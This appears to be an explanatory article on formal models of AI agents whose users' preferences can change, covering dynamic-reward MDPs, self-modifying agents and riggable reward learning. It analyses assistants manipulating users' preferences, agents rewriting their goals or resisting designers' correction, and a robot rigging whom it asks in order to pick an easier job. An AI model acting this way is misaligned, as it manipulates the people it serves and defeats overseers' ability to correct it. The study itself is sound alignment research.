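# Formal models of AI agents acting on changeable human preferences

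## Why do changeable preferences pose a problem for an AI's objective?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of an objective. When it works for a person, the objective is usually to satisfy that person's preferences. But preferences change, as when people tire of a food or lose faith in a cause, and the agent's own actions sometimes cause the change. The agent can therefore better meet its objective either by giving the person more of what she wants or by changing what she wants into something easier to supply. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, study this problem with models from decision theory and machine learning.

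A program that orders dinner every evening for a woman called Alice is enough to introduce those models.

### The standard model

Most of the work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes the agent's task with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state s is everything about the situation that matters for the decision, such as which restaurants are open, what is in the fridge and what Alice ate yesterday. An action a is something the assistant can do, such as ordering a salad, ordering a pizza, asking Alice a question or doing nothing. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows after the assistant takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, high for a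 dinner that suits Alice and low for one that doesn't.

A policy π is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. If the assistant follows a policy for a number of evenings, the result is a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in that run. The number of steps over which the rewards add up is the horizon H. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total,

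E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ],

where E_π means the average over everything that chance might bring while the agent follows π.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding such a policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions that brought more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Dinner has no such score, and writing a reward function for it by hand is harder than it looks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nobody can list and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats that a reward function would need.

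So developers often learn the reward function from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots, people compare outputs and pick the one they like better. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score well on that model. To turn picks into numbers, developers need some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability that a person picks A over B is

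e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Alice picks the option with the higher reward more reliably when the gap in reward is larger. If she picks pizza over salad about 73 times in 100, the formula gives pizza a reward one unit higher than salad's.

### One reward function, and two requests

The sum above uses the same R at every time step, so it scores Alice's dinner by the same standard on the first evening and on the thousandth. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption and argue that existing alignment methods generally rely on it.

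The paper's opening example shows how changeable preferences pose a problem for an AI's objective. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

It is unclear whether the assistant should obey the earlier Alice or the later one. The earlier Alice foresaw this moment and left instructions for it, but the later Alice is the one who will eat the dinner, and adults are entitled to change their minds. The MDP can't resolve the conflict because both requests come from Alice and it has only one reward function for her. In practice, the assistant's choice would depend on when the developers learned that function. It would refuse if they learned it on the day of the resolution, and order the food if they learned it from her ratings on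 the evening of the fast food. The developers' decision about when to collect data would therefore settle a question about Alice's autonomy, probably without anyone noticing.

Carroll and colleagues then consider a worse case, in which the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her health concerns leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she goes back to eating badly and is content. She endorses what happened, but at the beginning she might have found it horrifying and called it manipulation.

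This second version raises a further question about which changes in a person an agent may cause. No weighting of the two Alices' preferences answers it, because the assistant helped produce one of the Alices. The problem resembles that of combining different people's preferences, but voting rules normally treat the voters' preferences as given. Forbidding all influence is also difficult, because an assistant that reminds Alice of her resolution every evening influences her too, and people use tutoring programs and therapy chatbots partly to change themselves.

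### Manipulation without a manipulator

The soothing assistant need not have a hidden motive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice rates a healthy dinner at 5 while she worries about her health. Three evenings of reassurance annoy her, and she rates each at 1, but they end the worry, and from then on she rates fast food at 8. Over thirty evenings, healthy dinners earn a total of 150, while reassurance followed by fast food earns 3 + 27 × 8 = 219. A learning algorithm that finds both policies will keep the second.

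That calculation treats Alice's worry as a fact about the environment, like the pizzeria's opening hours, but one that the assistant's actions can change. It has no term for deceit, or even for influence as a distinct kind of act. The algorithm can learn by trial and error, without a theory of her psychology. Alice's earlier self would score the same thirty evenings very differently. If she rates fast food at 0, the soothing policy earns 3 points and the other policy earns 150, which reverses their ranking.

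Training may not find a policy even if that policy scores highly. The algorithm has to try the reassurance and then receive a higher score for it, which may never happen if training is short or poorly run. The arithmetic shows only that the agent has an incentive. Still, better optimisation makes such an agent more likely to find the policy that its objective rewards, which is a concern if progress in the field consists largely of better optimisation.

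### Preferences, beliefs and appetite

Not every change in what Alice asks for is a change in her preferences. She might order her favourite burger after reading that it is less salty than she thought. She still has the same goal of staying healthy and has only changed her belief about the burger. She might come home exhausted and want comfort, then be back to normal by morning. She might turn down breakfast because she has just had breakfast. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in belief, satiation and bodily states such as hunger should generally not count as changes of reward function.

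The distinction matters for the soothing assistant, but the example leaves open which kind of change Alice underwent. If the assistant falsely persuaded her that fast food would do her no harm, the developers could in principle score each dinner as she would rate it if her beliefs were correct. If she instead knows the risks as well as she ever did but has stopped minding them, there is no error to correct, and her earlier and later selves disagree about what matters.

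Reward learning tends to lose this distinction because the Bradley–Terry formula can explain a person's choices only by reward. If Alice picks pizza over salad 73 times in 100 when hungry and 27 times in 100 after a large lunch, the fitted reward gap between pizza and salad goes from +1 to −1, as though her tastes had reversed. Mistakes also get counted as evidence of what a person wants. A method that assumes people choose well may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who gives in to a doughnut wanted it all along, whatever she had said beforehand. Carroll and colleagues call this choice model clearly wrong, though it remains the most common one.

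For this reason they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique returns when applied to her as she is now. Applying the technique to the same person eighty years apart would almost certainly give different results. The symbol θ stands for her preference state (their term is "cognitive state"), meaning everything in her at a given time that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions, and R_θ is the corresponding reward function. Beliefs and moods are part of θ to the extent that the technique fails to separate them out.

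If the shifts in Alice's feedback were only measurement error, a better method could recover the one true reward function behind them. Carroll and colleagues reply that either the method would have to correct for every bias in her feedback, or she would have to give feedback free of bias. The first option runs into an impossibility result: behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. Alice would order the same dinner if she loved pizza and chose what she liked, or if she hated pizza and chose what she disliked. The second option would require her to be what philosophers call an ideal observer, who is fully informed, calm and impartial, and on one account omniscient. No one giving feedback will be in that state. This is a strong argument that developers can't find a true reward function, but a weaker argument that Alice doesn't have one, although Carroll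 and colleagues also doubt that she does.

### Where the question came from

Economists studied conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences long before AI assistants existed. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans her consumption over time and can revise the plan later. She gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. Strotz showed that she will generally abandon the plan, even if everything turns out as she expected.

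Suppose, for example, that Alice gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. A burger brings her 6 units of pleasure that evening and 8 units of harm the day after. On Sunday, when she plans Monday's dinner, she halves both numbers, gets 3 − 4 = −1, and resolves to eat salad. On Monday the pleasure counts in full but the harm is still halved, so she gets 6 − 4 = 2 and orders the burger. Strotz proved that she avoids such reversals only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that each further day shrinks the weight by the same factor. With a factor of one half, Sunday's sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and Monday's is 6 − 4 = 2, so she plans to eat the burger and does.

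A person who foresees this can choose the best plan that she will actually follow, or she can bind herself in advance. Strotz wrote that he bound himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. He opened the article with Odysseus ordering his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. An assistant that accepts Alice's first request takes on the crew's role, because it agrees to hold her to that request even if she later asks it to stop.

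He also asked which date's wishes should count when someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later wants to revoke it. He answered that the economist's ideal of letting consumers decide for themselves has no meaning here, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." He tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as that future starts a couple of years off. This is sensible advice against impatience, since a decision about the distant future isn't swayed by immediate temptation, but it helps much less when someone's values have changed. Much of the later economics stayed close to the case of impatience. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for instance by repeatedly putting off a task.

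Philosophers have questioned whether a rational person should care equally about all the times of her life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agony yesterday, which he has since forgotten, or will have one hour later today. He hopes for the ten hours, and he thinks most people would too and would not call this irrational. If he is right, what a person wants depends on where she is in time, and it is unclear from which date an assistant should evaluate Alice's life as a whole. Parfit also held that a person has no reason to fulfil desires she no longer cares about, though Luper, who reports this thesis in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts it. On that view, Alice's resolution lapses once she stops caring about it, even if the assistant talked her out of caring, which is a good reason to hesitate before building the thesis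 into a machine.

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) addresses a problem these writers did not have to consider, a powerful optimiser working on the person from outside. Russell proposes that machines should have no goals of their own and should seek to satisfy human preferences, which they would have to learn. But a machine that aims to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. For example, if social media software selects content to maximise clicks, it can do better by making users more predictable than by studying the tastes they already have, and Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable. This argument concerns what the objective rewards, and evidence is needed to establish whether deployed systems behave this way. Russell and the other researchers behind the Alice example responded by including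 this possibility in the MDP itself, where the reward function depends on the person's preference state and actions can change that state.

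## How does a dynamic-reward MDP represent a person whose preferences can be changed?

Carroll and colleagues call their extended model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states, actions and policies of the ordinary model, but the person now has a preference state that can change during a run, and each preference state comes with its own reward function. A DR-MDP has five components:

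- S, the set of states s. As before, a state describes the outside situation, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ, the set of preference states θ that the person could be in.
- A, the set of actions a open to the agent.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition function. It gives the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's preference state becomes θ′ after the agent takes action a in situation s with the person in θ.
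- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

The transition function determines how both the situation and the person's preferences change. For example, the dinner program's reassurance can change Alice's preferences without changing what is in the fridge, and her new preferences can later affect the fridge's contents. Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

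Each preference state θ has its own reward function, which assigns a score to every event (s, a, s′). Because the event doesn't include the preference state, this covers events that happen while the person is in a different preference state. For example, on the day of her resolution, Alice might give 0 to the fast-food dinner she will want in a year, while the later Alice gives it 8. The model includes both scores. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has one member.

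### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system either exposes a user called Bob to conspiracy theories or does nothing at each step. The outside situation never changes, so S has one member. Bob has two possible preference states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one.

| Action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score | Bob's next preference state |
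|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 | natural |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 | influenced |

One exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and one step without exposure turns him back. Nobody's mind works like that, but a crude example is enough to show that a plausible-looking objective can go wrong.

Each column of scores applies to the whole run, whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob gives −100 to an exposure even after his conversion, because he doesn't want the system feeding conspiracy theories to the man he might become. Influenced Bob wants the exposures to continue even if he loses his new convictions. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that a reward-learning method might plausibly return if someone questioned Bob in each state, and they acknowledge that the example depends on these numbers.

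A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E_π [ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ],

with the same θ in every term, regardless of what happens to the person along the way. Over three steps, a system that always does nothing earns 30 by natural Bob's scores and −300 by influenced Bob's. A system that shows him conspiracy theories every time earns −300 and 300. Each Bob has exactly one best policy, and it is the other's worst.

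A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. Bob's case is ambiguous, but a change in preferences doesn't always create ambiguity. If influenced Bob rated inaction at 60 and conspiracy theories at 50, he would still be very different from natural Bob, but both would prefer inaction. Even in an ambiguous case, a person's earlier and later selves can agree on a lot. Alice's may disagree about salad and pizza while both preferring either one to no dinner.

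The definition counts only reachable preference states, meaning those that have a positive probability under at least one policy. If the system had no conspiracy theories to show, Θ would not include influenced Bob, and the ambiguity would disappear. A more persuasive agent can bring about more preference states, so its developers may have more sets of preferences to satisfy, some of which could exist only because the agent is persuasive. The restriction also excludes the calmer and better-informed person Bob might aspire to be but can't become. Carroll and colleagues adopt it to keep the analysis simple, and including unreachable states could only make unanimity harder.

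### An objective scores whole runs

When the preference states give different scores, someone has to decide how to weigh them. The model represents that decision as a utility function U(ξ), which assigns one number to each trajectory ξ, the full record of situations, preference states and actions. A policy is optimal for U if it maximises the expected value of U(ξ).

For Bob, U could add up natural Bob's scores, influenced Bob's scores, or the score Bob gives each step at the time. The last option favours making him a conspiracy theorist in any run of three steps or more. U could also give his early preferences more weight than his late ones, or penalise any run in which he changes. All of these are consistent with the description of Bob, because it contains only his scores and the way he changes.

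The objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are all built from sums of rewards over time. They note that philosophers dispute whether a person's well-being over time is such a sum, and that adding one self's rewards to another's requires both selves to use the same scale. When natural Bob answers −100 and influenced Bob answers 100, it is far from obvious that the two answers are equally strong.

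### What counts as influence

To say that the system influenced Bob, one has to say how he would have turned out otherwise. The model uses an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the agent does nothing at every step. If ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …) stands for the person's history of preference states, then the natural preference evolution is the probability distribution over such histories under inaction, P(ξ^θ | π_noop). A policy π influences the person if

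P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. (The paper's formula ends the history at θ_{H−1}, before the last action has had its effect. Its own one-step examples make sense only if the history also includes θ_H.)

If the system takes no action, Bob starts and stays in his natural state, so any exposure to conspiracy theories before the end changes his history. If he instead starts as a conspiracy theorist, inaction would return him to his natural state after one step. A system that keeps showing him conspiracy theories therefore influences him, even though his preferences never change. A definition of influence based only on visible change would miss this kind of influence, which is called lock-in.

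The definition is broad. It covers welcome influence, such as a reminder that helps Alice keep her resolution or a tutor that gives a child a taste for algebra. It also covers tiny influence, since raising the probability of some preference history from 50% to 50.1% makes the distributions differ. Accidental influence counts as well. For example, suppose an agent's objective rewards only random behaviour. If that behaviour happens to alter people's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive even though it doesn't reward changing them. Carroll and colleagues prefer this breadth to earlier definitions that set accidental side effects aside, because they doubt that such effects are reliably harmless.

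The definition of an incentive is narrow, though, in that it requires every optimal policy to influence the person. If a policy that changes Bob and one that leaves him alone are both optimal, the objective creates no influence incentive, but training might still produce the policy that changes him. The absence of an incentive therefore doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a graded measure of influence. At each step, they measure the distance between the person's expected preference state under the agent's policy and under a baseline policy. They cap both the distance at any one step and the total over the run. The caps allow small effects, but comparing averages can miss large ones. Suppose Bob's politics lie on a line from −1 to 1 and he would stay at 0 without the agent. If the agent moves him to −1 or 1 with equal probability,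 his expected position is still 0, so the measured distance is zero. The definition based on whole distributions captures the difference.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

All of this assumes that the agent has an action that amounts to doing nothing, and that someone can work out what would follow from it. For a dinner program, doing nothing clearly means placing no order and sending no message, but a news feed has to show something. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a feed chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. They treat ordinary news as inaction because they expect that a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, though they describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change which policies count as influencing the reader, without changing what the feed does to her.

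The comparison also depends on when it starts. If Bob has used a service for five years, his preference state at step 0 already reflects its effects, and "inaction" means withdrawing the service from him. The resulting history is natural only in the sense that the agent does nothing from step 0 onward.

Calling a person's history without intervention "natural" does not make it good. Kanwal and Tran point out that a no-intervention baseline helps to limit manipulation but works poorly when a person's existing course reflects addiction or discrimination. For a teaching program, they suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison than no teaching. That seems right for judging a tutor, but the baseline is then no longer neutral, because somebody must first decide which tutor is good enough to be the standard. Carroll and colleagues defend inaction more modestly, as a device for theoretical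 analysis, and argue that developers who struggle to specify it have even more reason to be cautious about influence.

### Why not put the preference state into the state?

A reward function in an ordinary MDP can already depend on context, as the value of a sandwich depends on whether the eater is hungry. Readers who know MDPs may therefore suspect that a dynamic-reward MDP is unnecessary, since the state could be enlarged to (s, θ) and a single fixed reward function could take the person's condition into account.

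When Bob first sees a conspiracy theory, his preference state changes from natural to influenced. The fixed reward function must assign one number to this step. That number is −100 if it follows natural Bob's preferences, 100 if it follows influenced Bob's, and 0 if it averages the two. The enlarged state includes both preference states, but nothing in it is a reason to favour either.

Most people would probably evaluate each action using the state Bob is in when it occurs. This is the real-time objective, which judges each step by the preferences of that moment. It may be the right objective, but choosing it requires an argument, and a notation that makes it the default hides that. If the enlarged MDP is instead read as leaving the choice of state open, then, like a DR-MDP without a U(ξ), it doesn't specify an objective.

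Carroll and colleagues argue that a fixed reward function is also less expressive than a DR-MDP. It has only one score for showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob, while a DR-MDP has two, one from influenced Bob and one from natural Bob. The fixed function tends to leave out natural Bob's score, which is his opinion of a future in which a system has manipulated him and he is happy about it. That opinion is often what makes people uneasy about manipulation.

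The sandwich example avoids this problem because the hungry eater and the full eater can agree to a rule of serving food when the eater is hungry. Hunger can therefore safely be part of the state, with one reward function for both conditions. This doesn't work for the two Bobs because there is no rule they both accept.

### The reduction to an ordinary MDP

The objection is partly right. Carroll and colleagues state a theorem that for any DR-MDP and any choice of U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies.

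They prove it by building the MDP. Its state at time t is the whole history so far,

(s₀, θ₀, a₀, s₁, θ₁, a₁, …, s_t, θ_t).

After each action, the original transition function produces the next situation and preference state, and the new MDP appends them to the history. The reward is zero at every step until the end of the run, when the agent receives U(ξ). It can receive exactly that number because the final history is the trajectory. Any given policy now produces each trajectory with the same probability in both models, and each trajectory earns the same amount in both. The policy's expected score is therefore the same too, and so is the ranking of policies. (The agent must be free to base its actions on the whole history in both models, because some objectives require it.)

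In a three-step run, Bob's system chooses between two actions three times, so the new MDP is a tree with eight endpoints. A developer who sides with natural Bob assigns 30 to the endpoint where the system did nothing at every step and −300 to the one where it showed him conspiracy theories at every step. A developer who sides with influenced Bob assigns −300 to the first endpoint and 300 to the second. The tree has the same branches in both cases, and the theorem holds for both developers.

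So reinforcement learning can, in principle, still handle changing preferences. Once someone has chosen U, the agent faces a standard task with a fixed reward function. But choosing U means deciding how to resolve Bob's conflicting scores, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that. Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that the right behaviour may not be identifiable from the structure of a DR-MDP alone.

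The construction can require a lot of computation, since two actions and thirty steps produce a tree with more than a billion endpoints. Many objectives can be optimized with less memory. For the real-time objective, the agent only has to track the current situation and preference state. If the objective judges everything by the person's initial preferences, the agent must remember those too. If it uses her final preferences, the agent can keep a running total for each preference state, since it won't know until the end which total will count. Carroll and colleagues leave open which objectives, in general, can be optimized without the full history.

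The theorem also applies only to objectives that score runs one at a time. Such objectives can't, in general, enforce a rule that the agent must leave the probability of every preference history as it would be if the agent did nothing. Suppose that, left alone, Bob would end up liking jazz or folk with equal probability. A single run in which he ends up liking jazz doesn't show whether the agent followed the rule. The paper includes an objective with a rule of this sort and imposes the rule as a separate constraint on the policy.

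### Reading a training method as an objective

Developers rarely write down a U(ξ) for changing preferences. They usually maximise a sum of rewards R(s, a, s′) that does not include θ. Carroll and colleagues infer the implicit θ from the source of the feedback. When a recommender system earns reward for clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. When developers learn a reward model once and then train an agent on it, the rewards continue to reflect the preferences people had when the model was learned.

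This is a useful way to look at training, but a training method is not the same as an objective, and the authors warn that each correspondence rests on simplifications. Three assumptions are particularly important, and they also appear in the paper's account of how one could learn a DR-MDP from data.

One assumption is that the state reveals θ to the agent. If a recommender can't tell natural Bob from influenced Bob, it has to treat them alike, and can at best find a compromise for the mixture of users who look the same to it. In practice, a long record of clicks may stand in for θ. Carroll and colleagues cite simulated experiments in which researchers inferred users' preference states from their histories, although they took for granted how a preference state translates into choices.

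The model also assumes that people share the same dynamics, so two people in the same preference state respond to the same action in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities. A system learns how exposure affects Bob largely from how it affected other users. If conspiracy theories fascinate half of them and repel the other half, and nothing in θ distinguishes the two groups, then the learned effect describes users as a whole and may be wrong for Bob.

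The paper's procedure for learning a DR-MDP relies on the same idea to find the reward functions. The developers don't have to wait for Bob to pass through every preference state, because other people are already in those states. They could question existing conspiracy theorists and use their answers as the scores Bob would give after being influenced. This is practical, but it assumes that a man converted by a recommender last week wants the same things as people who reached similar views over twenty years. If he doesn't, θ has to describe him in more detail, and the developers need data from more kinds of people.

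Finally, a recommender that never tried to change users' preferences during training may not learn to do so, even if its objective favours it.

When these assumptions hold only roughly, the objective describes what training rewards and gives a poor forecast of what a particular system will do.

### Beliefs, drift and whole populations

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the DR-MDP work ignores the layers of human preference, which they list as passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A preference state θ could include all four, because the set Θ doesn't limit what a state may contain. But R_θ still has to combine them into one number per event, which hides any conflict between Alice's appetite and her values. Kanwal and Tran's own model measures such conflict separately.

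It also gives the person a belief state b, apart from θ, and adds a variable m for the way the system presents information and options. Situation, preferences and beliefs then change together:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m),

where x is the outside situation. The agent's policy chooses a, while designers and institutions set m. This helps with the case of the soothing dinner assistant, because a false belief that fast food is harmless would show up in b, and a loss of concern about health would show up in θ. Carroll and colleagues agree that separate beliefs would be useful, but add that the designers would still have to choose an objective under which the agent gains nothing by deceiving her.

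Kanwal and Tran also argue that, once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until someone says which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion, so this is hardly an objection to the model. Kanwal and Tran propose instead to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory, within limits on how the system may change her. In DR-MDP terms, true well-being is another U(ξ), and it is hard to observe. They leave others to choose the distance measures, tolerances and baseline, and they report no experiments.

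Another line of work treats changing preferences mainly as something for the agent to track. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a user whose hidden preferences can drift at any time and an agent that keeps a written memory of them and updates it from feedback. The paper defines the best action as the one that suits the user's true preferences at that moment. This standard is sensible when preferences drift on their own, but if the agent's actions cause some of the drift, even a perfectly accurate memory can contain preferences that the agent produced.

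Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a whole population in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, in contrast to what they call single-agent formalisms such as the DR-MDP. Each user has values V and a personal assistant with a model M of those values. At every step, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards M, because she relies on an assistant that acts on M. They also move a fraction w of the way towards E, the values that would serve her best in present conditions. In addition, her values drift at random and move towards those of her neighbours.

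Leave out the neighbours and the random drift, and let E move at a steady speed v. The assistant's model then trails the user by v/λ, and the user trails E by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ).

If α is four times λ, she lags five times as far behind as she would without the assistant. When conditions stop changing, M catches up with V and the pull disappears. If conditions partly follow what the population values, the assistants slow change overall, because each user's delay holds back the institutions that the others are adapting to. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

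The assistants in the population model don't maximise anything, but they still hold people back by acting on outdated information about them. The model therefore shows how influence can arise without an influence incentive. It also suggests a remedy, which is an assistant that learns faster (a higher λ). Under a DR-MDP, this remedy would need more scrutiny, because an agent that knows exactly what Bob wants now and maximises his satisfaction over many steps may be better able to change his preferences.

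The lag follows from the assumption that assistants pull users towards their past values. How strong that pull is in real life is an empirical question. The lag counts as harmful in the model only because E supplies a standard from outside the user. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical prescription, and they note that resisting a society's direction is sometimes morally necessary. If E moved towards conspiracy theories, an assistant that kept Bob at his old values would score badly, though natural Bob would be grateful for it.

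## How else has an agent's power over its own standard of success been modelled?

A DR-MDP places the changeable standard of success inside the person. Earlier researchers mostly placed it inside the agent, either in its program code or in its running estimate of what people want. A third approach uses a diagram of what affects what, without specifying where the standard is.

### An agent that can rewrite its own goal

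Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that can edit its own code. At each step t its action has two parts,

a_t = (ǎ_t, u_{t+1}),

where ǎ_t is an ordinary act in the world, such as a chess move, and u_{t+1} is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. A utility function scores the history so far with a number between 0 and 1. An agent that leaves its goal alone simply picks u_{t+1} = u_t. It adds up its utilities over an endless future, with each further step shrunk by a factor γ below 1. The designers judge it by u₁, the function they gave it.

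In the paper's example, the agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it gains by typing the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of doing this:

- A hedonistic value function scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have by then.
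- An ignorant value function scores every step by the present utility function, and predicts that the agent will go on acting as it does now, even after a rewrite.
- A realistic value function also scores every step by the present utility function, but predicts that a rewritten agent will act on its new one.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that γ is 0.9 and that good chess scores an average of 0.5 per step under the original function. An agent that rates every position as perfect has no reason to play well, so suppose it moves at random and scores 0.1 per step. A steady 0.5 per step adds up, with discounting, to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

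| Value function | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of rewriting it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Leave it alone |

The 1.4 consists of 0.5 for one last good move and 0.9 for the random play that follows.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. No policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − γ) in total, and a hedonistic agent reaches that limit by rewriting its goal, so the rewrite is always optimal. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its later actions optimal by u₁. Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. The newer theorem covers every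 optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

If the designers got u₁ wrong, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will want to switch its learning off. The theorem protects only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. A chess agent that values the reward it receives could still tamper with the program that reports the score.

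For an assistant serving Alice, the hedonistic rule corresponds to the real-time objective, and the realistic rule is closer to judging everything by her initial preferences. The realistic agent performs well because performance is measured by u₁, which Everitt and colleagues tacitly assume captures what the designers want. We can't make a similar assumption about what Alice happened to want on the first day, so the realistic agent's success doesn't show that her initial preferences are the safe choice.

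### An agent that learns its goal on the job

Designers who can't write down the right goal may prefer an agent that learns it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. Because a person's feedback affects the agent's score, the agent can change its score by influencing that feedback.

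A reward-learning process ρ is a rule that takes a complete history h of actions and observations and gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

The formula scores the whole run by whatever the agent has concluded at the end of it.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The same numbers can describe a household robot that doesn't know whether its job is to cook or to wash. It can ask either Carol or Dan, and it treats the first answer as final. Cooking is easier to do well, so a run scores 10 points under the cooking reward function and 1 under the washing one. Whether the robot learns anything by asking depends on what it believes Carol and Dan would answer.

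If it knows that Carol and Dan agree, but not on what, the question works as it should. There is a fact about the household, and either person will reveal it. The process is then uninfluenceable, which means that some rule η assigns reward functions to environments μ in such a way that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

An environment here is a full description of how the world would respond to anything the robot did, including what Carol and Dan would say. So the robot's actions can change what it knows about its job, but not the job itself.

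If the robot is instead certain that Carol would say "cook" and Dan would say "wash", it chooses its job by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if, at every point in the run, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same under every policy.

A household where Carol and Dan each decide by their own coin flip falls between these cases. The process is unriggable because the robot has an even chance of either job whomever it asks, but it is still influenceable. If the flips lead Carol to say "cook" and Dan to say "wash", the robot would become sure of cooking after asking Carol and sure of washing after asking Dan, though no single fact about the household could justify both conclusions.

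Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour.

However, an uninfluenceable process can still lead to bad behaviour if it ties the reward to the wrong facts. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent's reward is for that colour to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it can then earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. Converting the process into an uninfluenceable one doesn't remove this incentive,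 because the conversion preserves optimal behaviour. It treats how the coin would land after a swap and how it would land without one as two separate facts, and it adds strange reward functions, such as one and a half times a win for white minus half a win for black.

Riggable processes can have worse results. Suppose the earlier robot, which knows both answers, loses 1 point for asking Carol, whatever the job turns out to be.

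| Action | Score by the cooking function | Score by the washing function | Function the robot ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Carol | 9 | 0 | Cooking |
| Ask Dan | 10 | 1 | Washing |

Asking Dan is better by both reward functions, but the robot asks Carol because it compares the 9 it would get as a cook with the 1 it would get as a washer. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate reward functions leads the agent to do it. A riggable process doesn't always cause this loss, since without the penalty the robot would sacrifice nothing.

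They also trained agents on the career question in a small grid, where reaching the money earns a banker 10, reaching the stethoscope earns a doctor 1, and each step costs 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the trained agent walked to her and back before collecting the money, for a total of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9, but the agent's learning rule ignored even a predictable answer until the agent had asked. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money, because its rule gave banking a probability of one half until it asked. Its total was 4.9 under that rule but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, by which an agent that took the predictable answer as given earned 0.9.

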